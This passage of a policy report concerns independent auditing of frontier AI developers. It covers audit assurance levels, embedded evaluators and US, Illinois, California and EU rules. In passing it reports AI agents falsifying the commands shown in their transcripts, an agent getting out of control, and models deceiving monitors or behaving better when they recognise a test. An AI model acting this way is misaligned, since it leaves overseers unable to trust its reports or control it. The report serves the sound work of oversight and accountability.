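Brundage and colleagues assumed large investments starting soon in their estimates for the top two levels, and called both estimates uncertain. They put the cost of AAL-1 at $300,000 to $600,000, and of the top levels at several million dollars a year. AAL-4 draws on ideas from arms control and would suit an agreement between the United States and China in which each side assumed the other was trying to cheat.

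In the invented case of the virus trials, an AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the second trial with biology graduates, because the auditor would have tested the model, read what the company provided and largely taken its statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and can detect selective reporting of favourable results. Detecting a withheld result, one of the four ways an assessment can mislead, therefore normally requires at least AAL-2.

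Most outside work before the summer of 2026 reached AAL-1 at best. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has some features of AAL-2, since it lasts four months and covers intermediate versions of models, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. But an AAL-2 auditor interviews staff across the company, while OpenAI selects the people Apollo may meet. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic could take METR further, depending on how much of the company that access covers. No developer has announced anything like AAL-3, in which the auditor can investigate any concern it has.

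The proposal also requires more independence at higher levels. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit, a variety of income sources, and published terms. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. METR already meets that condition. Apollo charges the companies it examines, so it could meet the condition only if a common fund or a government paid instead.

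### Rules for assessors, and someone to check them

The assessors have begun to write shared rules. Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. The forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an outside assessment, covering the assessor's independence, the access it needs and what it should disclose about the work. A reader can ask whether an assessment met the standard without interpreting a private contract.

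AEF-1 is voluntary, and the organisations behind it benefit if developers come to see forum members as the proper choice of assessor. Its strength will depend on whether assessors refuse work that doesn't meet its requirements. There are so few good assessors that a joint refusal could hurt a developer that wants a respected name on its report. But the developer could still hire a consultancy outside the forum, and many readers wouldn't know the difference.

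Brundage and colleagues want stricter conflict-of-interest rules than most assessors have now. These include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods before an auditor can join a developer or a developer's employee can become an auditor. Cooling-off periods would make hiring harder for METR, which recruits from the same small group of people as the companies. If the periods were too long, assessors would have no one who has trained a large model.

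They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. The proposed AI body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. For AAL-3 audits, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself, much as the back-check teams in Gujarat inspected the auditors' readings.

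An overseer with access to the full report would help most where the evidence is secret, because the public can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a weak argument. The risk is that the overseer would come from the same small circle as the other assessors. The paper's long list of authors includes staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch, and the lead author works for an organisation that promotes AI auditing. They know the subject well, but the system they propose would need many more people with their expertise.

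### Does deep access make an assessor dependent?

Some people fear that embedded evaluators will effectively end up working for the company. They will eat with its engineers, rely on its staff to explain its systems and learn secrets they can't repeat. If they upset the company, they may lose an opportunity that no other developer offers. Stosz himself has asked whether companies will grant access "in a way that does not undermine their independence and credibility".

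Transluce's September investigation shows the advantages of working outside OpenAI. Transluce found activity by OpenAI's agents in public archives, so it needed nobody's permission and could publish the requests it found. An embedded team that found the same activity in OpenAI's logs might have had to negotiate with the company over each line it published.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing from outside can't answer the most important questions. It says tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside has heard of it. Much depends on whether the company's monitors cover all its systems and whether anyone responds to an alarm, which no test of the model alone will reveal. A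 model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem they call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than anything it sells. An assessor who correctly finds the public product well controlled can still give readers a false impression of the company. Apollo gains commercially if developers accept the case for embedding assessors, but the case is sound, because an outsider can discover that an agent got out, as Transluce did, but not that staff saw an alert and decided not to stop the run.

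Concern about assessors' dependence on AI companies is reasonable, but keeping assessors at a distance wouldn't remove that dependence. In its pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, METR had only shallow access and couldn't publish at all. It was dependent because the companies decided whether it could examine the models and what it could disclose, and they would have had the same power over a deeper investigation.

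Limiting the developer's power over assessors would therefore make more sense than limiting assessors' access. A developer could agree not to end an assessment early because of what it found, and could let someone else choose the next assessor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors publicly report whether the evidence supports specific safety claims by the developer, which would at least make it obvious if they avoided one. Developers could also continue not to pay for assessments, as in METR's case, or pay through a common fund.

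None of these terms would help with friendships or with secrets the company is entitled to keep, so it is useful to have some assessors who never work inside the company. If Transluce had found the September activity while METR was working at OpenAI, people could have asked why METR had missed it.

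## Which laws and commitments now require outside checks?

As of December 2026, no American law required a frontier developer to let an outsider check its safety work. Illinois will be the first state to require this, in 2028. Assessors such as METR and Apollo have worked inside AI companies only because the companies agreed. Several laws require developers to publish their own assessments and report certain incidents, and the leading companies have promised more than the laws require.

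### Publishing the company's own findings

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The two laws are similar, and both put most of their duties on large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a large frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and took in over $500 million in the previous year.

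In Illinois, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish these summaries in a system card, as it can in California, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to report that.

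In the invented case of the virus trials, New York's law would have required the company to summarise the graduates' results as well as the amateurs' if it ran both trials under its safety framework. The company could have avoided this by calling the second trial separate research. It could also have redacted the result for public safety, but it would then have had to keep the original for five years and describe, as far as safety allowed, what kind of material it was removing and why. The senator might then at least have known that there was something to ask about.

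New York also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban covers exaggerating a risk as well as downplaying it, so in principle the state could pursue a company that invented a danger to impress investors. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should protect most sincere warnings.

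One large gap in these laws is that each company writes its own framework. New York can fine a company for breaking its promises, so the company's lawyers have a reason to promise as little as possible. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause without breaking the law.

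New York's law also covers too few subjects. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, which excludes bias, energy use, job losses and dependence on chatbots. Companies must therefore report on a danger they already discuss at length, but not on the subjects their reports tend to omit.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 20 minutes, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt it more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the clause that sets these penalties applies only to large ones. In California, too, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

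### Audits in Illinois

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its disclosure rules are much like New York's and take effect on the same day. From 1 January 2028, it also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. A developer that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to hire one.

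Illinois requires an audit of AI developers but lets the developer choose the auditor. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, the auditor need only follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence, and share no financial interest with the developer. Illinois has no licence or registry for these auditors and no board to discipline them. If enforced, a strict reading of the rule on financial interests might exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group.

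The auditor is entitled to all the materials it needs, provided that it follows the developer's security rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which it must also send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum fines are the same as New York's.

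Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the act as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that the process works. That is an advance, but the audit covers compliance with the framework requirements, and the developer still writes the framework. If the developer sets a capability threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it, an auditor can correctly certify that the developer has followed its policy.

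The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If this or a similar bill became law, developers might be able to meet Illinois's audit requirements by complying with the federal ones. The state must list any federal audit rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

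### Approved auditors in California

Two California laws enacted on 9 September 2026 regulate the people who audit AI but don't require any developer to hire them.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to decide how to approve "independent verification organisations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess a market-rate fee, provided it doesn't depend on the result. They must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and changes in their funding. The agency will be able to suspend or end an approval for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor security.

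Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but the law gives them a reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A clean audit could therefore be worth buying as legal protection. Unfortunately, this also makes auditors known for clean audits more attractive.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits it covers, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job. Brundage and colleagues wanted cooling-off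 periods of this kind. Without one, an auditor can apparently apply for a job at a company as soon as the audit ends.

Illinois will require audits without approving the auditors, while California will approve auditors but leave audits optional. A developer could use an auditor registered with California for its Illinois audit, but neither state requires this.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for such models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, but the Act allows the company to do all the testing itself. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from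 theft and report serious incidents.

In the EU, the outside check comes from a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The developers choose the evaluators. They send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. Most of the leading American developers signed the code. Meta refused, but it is still bound by the Act and must show compliance another way.

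Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These are the only binding rules described here that let a government choose who does the checking. The fines are also much larger, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $81 billion, 3 per cent would be about $2.4 billion.

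### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports these internal controls, audits and board oversight.

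Under the accord, the company chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the signatories will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, according to the wording reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four commitments involves publishing them.

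The accord contains no penalty either. It may still have a little legal force, because American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, and a company that advertised audits it never had could face a complaint. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Trump has asked a new Super Intelligence Force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of the group's creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due around the beginning of February 2027.

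An executive order in June set up a separate voluntary scheme, in which the government asks to examine advanced models before release. The final order sets the requested access period at about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies don't choose who examines their models under this scheme, but they can refuse the examination.

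Anthropic pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By the end of November, both had evaluators in place or under contract. Apollo's four months as an evaluator at OpenAI will run into 2027, so it is too early to know how the companies will react to a damaging report. No law requires either company to continue, and each can choose different evaluators next time.

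Conrad Stosz told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that it was "a little ambiguous" what embedding meant. The November contracts cleared up some of the ambiguity, but his objection that the companies set the terms and choose the evaluators still holds. OpenAI picked all four assessors, including Stosz's employer. The Illinois law won't remove this problem, because it also lets the developer choose.

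| Instrument | Who is bound | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | External tests for code signatories, with exceptions | Developer, or Commission if it intervenes | Summaries in some cases | 3% of turnover or €15m | Enforceable since August 2026 |
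| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | None required | – | Framework, report with each model | $1m per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | None required | – | Framework, report with each model | $1m, then $3m | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | Annual audit | Developer | Also audit summary and redacted report | $1m, then $3m | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
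| California SB 813 | Organisations seeking approval | Optional | Developer | Approval criteria | Loss of approval | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Optional | Developer | Register of auditors | Removal and referral to attorney general | January 2029 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | External auditor or evaluator | Company | Nothing promised | None | Signed September 2026 |
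| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Assessors inside the company | Company | Depends on the contract | None | Since autumn 2026 |

### How unwelcome information gets out

Employees often know more than an auditor can find, and some of the new laws protect those who come forward. In California, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting system. Employees who file reports must receive monthly updates, and the company's directors must receive a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Employees can also call a hotline run by the state's attorney general. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

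The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Tom Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI's economic research would have met neither condition. Employees must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, which excludes outside evaluators and journalists. If Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak are right that OpenAI dismissed them over their contacts with evaluators, this part of the law would probably not have helped them.

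Non-disparagement agreements, such as the promise not to criticise OpenAI that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, raise a similar problem. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects, and a federal rule bars companies from stopping anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the regulator. That rule could matter more now that Anthropic sells shares to the public and has described its risks to investors. But a company can still pay for silence about embarrassing but legal matters. For example, a researcher who thinks her employer studies the wrong dangers has no breach to report, even though the public may need to hear her criticism.

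Mandatory incident reporting doesn't depend on anyone's courage. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger, while California allows 15 days in ordinary cases. The difficulty is in the definition. Under New York's act, the theft of a model's files counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. So does a loss of control over a model. (Signatories of the European code, by contrast, must report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model, within five days of learning of it.)

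If New York's law had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach, because nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The agents that falsified the commands shown in their transcripts might fit that category, but only if their behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI would have been the first to judge that. An espionage campaign like the one Anthropic reported in 2025 would almost certainly not have required a report.

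The 72 hours also begin only when the developer decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to believe so, which means a company can be punished for not reporting a known incident but not for failing to notice one. The reports are confidential. New York exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in 2028. Secrecy may make companies more candid with officials, but it prevents the public from comparing developers' records. New York does let members of the public file reports, so an outside group that finds an incident, as Transluce did, could report it to the state.

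Researchers who test products without permission have the least protection. Trying to break a chatbot's safeguards through an ordinary account may violate the company's terms of use. The company can close the account and might threaten to sue under the federal anti-hacking law. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't bind companies, and a study of bias or emotional dependence may not count as security research.

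Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practices without shielding anyone from liability for real harm. Neither New York's act nor SB 813 contains one. The European code comes closest, because signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions. But that promise covers evaluators to whom the company has granted access under criteria it publishes itself, so it may not protect researchers the company would rather exclude. Even with a broader safe harbour, researchers could still test only the released product.

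### Objections to mandatory checks

The laws passed so far largely exempt small firms, which opponents of mandates often argue can't afford to comply. While SB 53 was still a bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, a limited audit at Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000 would cost 0.12 per cent of revenue, which is hardly enough to keep out a rival that can already afford to train a frontier model. But because the threshold is based on revenue, a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could build a very capable model and have to publish only a basic description of it.

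California's auditor scheme may hurt small auditors more than small developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) relayed an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 auditors signed up, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might not. The final version also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some requirements. The fees are not yet set, and other public money may fund part of the scheme, but the state could still have fewer of the specialists it most needs.

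Another objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, list this among the dangers, and the Illinois law is vulnerable to it because an auditor can satisfy the law by comparing a company's conduct with the company's own policy. However, simple checks can still be useful. New York's law requires a company to publish its safety report by the time it releases the model, which anyone can check. A similar rule would have covered Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, if the model was large enough. An auditor with a basic checklist could also have asked OpenAI what its staff did about the alert in June.

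The claim that the methods are too immature is harder to answer. Andrew Strait, who recently left AISI, told the Associated Press that AI has no universal testing standards like those for restaurants, banks and airlines. The Illinois act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but METR's three estimates for one set of runs show how little agreement there is on measurement. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and Illinois will require only one audit a year.

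This is a good argument against making a company pass a particular test, but a much weaker one against requiring access. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it claims, and whether it left any out, without a settled theory of how dangerous AI is. Auditors are also unlikely to develop better methods while companies can refuse to let them in. To keep results from going stale, Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of the parts that change fastest and a new review after a major release or serious incident. The FRONTIER Act's "ongoing assessment" would be closer to this than an annual audit.

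Companies may also capture the standards. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. New York's law requires each developer to explain how it incorporates "industry consensus best practices", and the White House accord lets its signatories set the standards. If those companies agree that a weak test is good practice, an honest auditor may certify that they have all passed it. This could be worse than no audits, because readers would mistake the certificate for independent evidence.

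Engineers have to be involved because few other people know how these systems work, and California's working groups must also include safety experts. Rival developers may object to a standard that one of them has shaped to suit itself. But none of them gains from a rule that makes every developer hand over its unfavourable results, so the safety experts are likely to be outnumbered on that issue.
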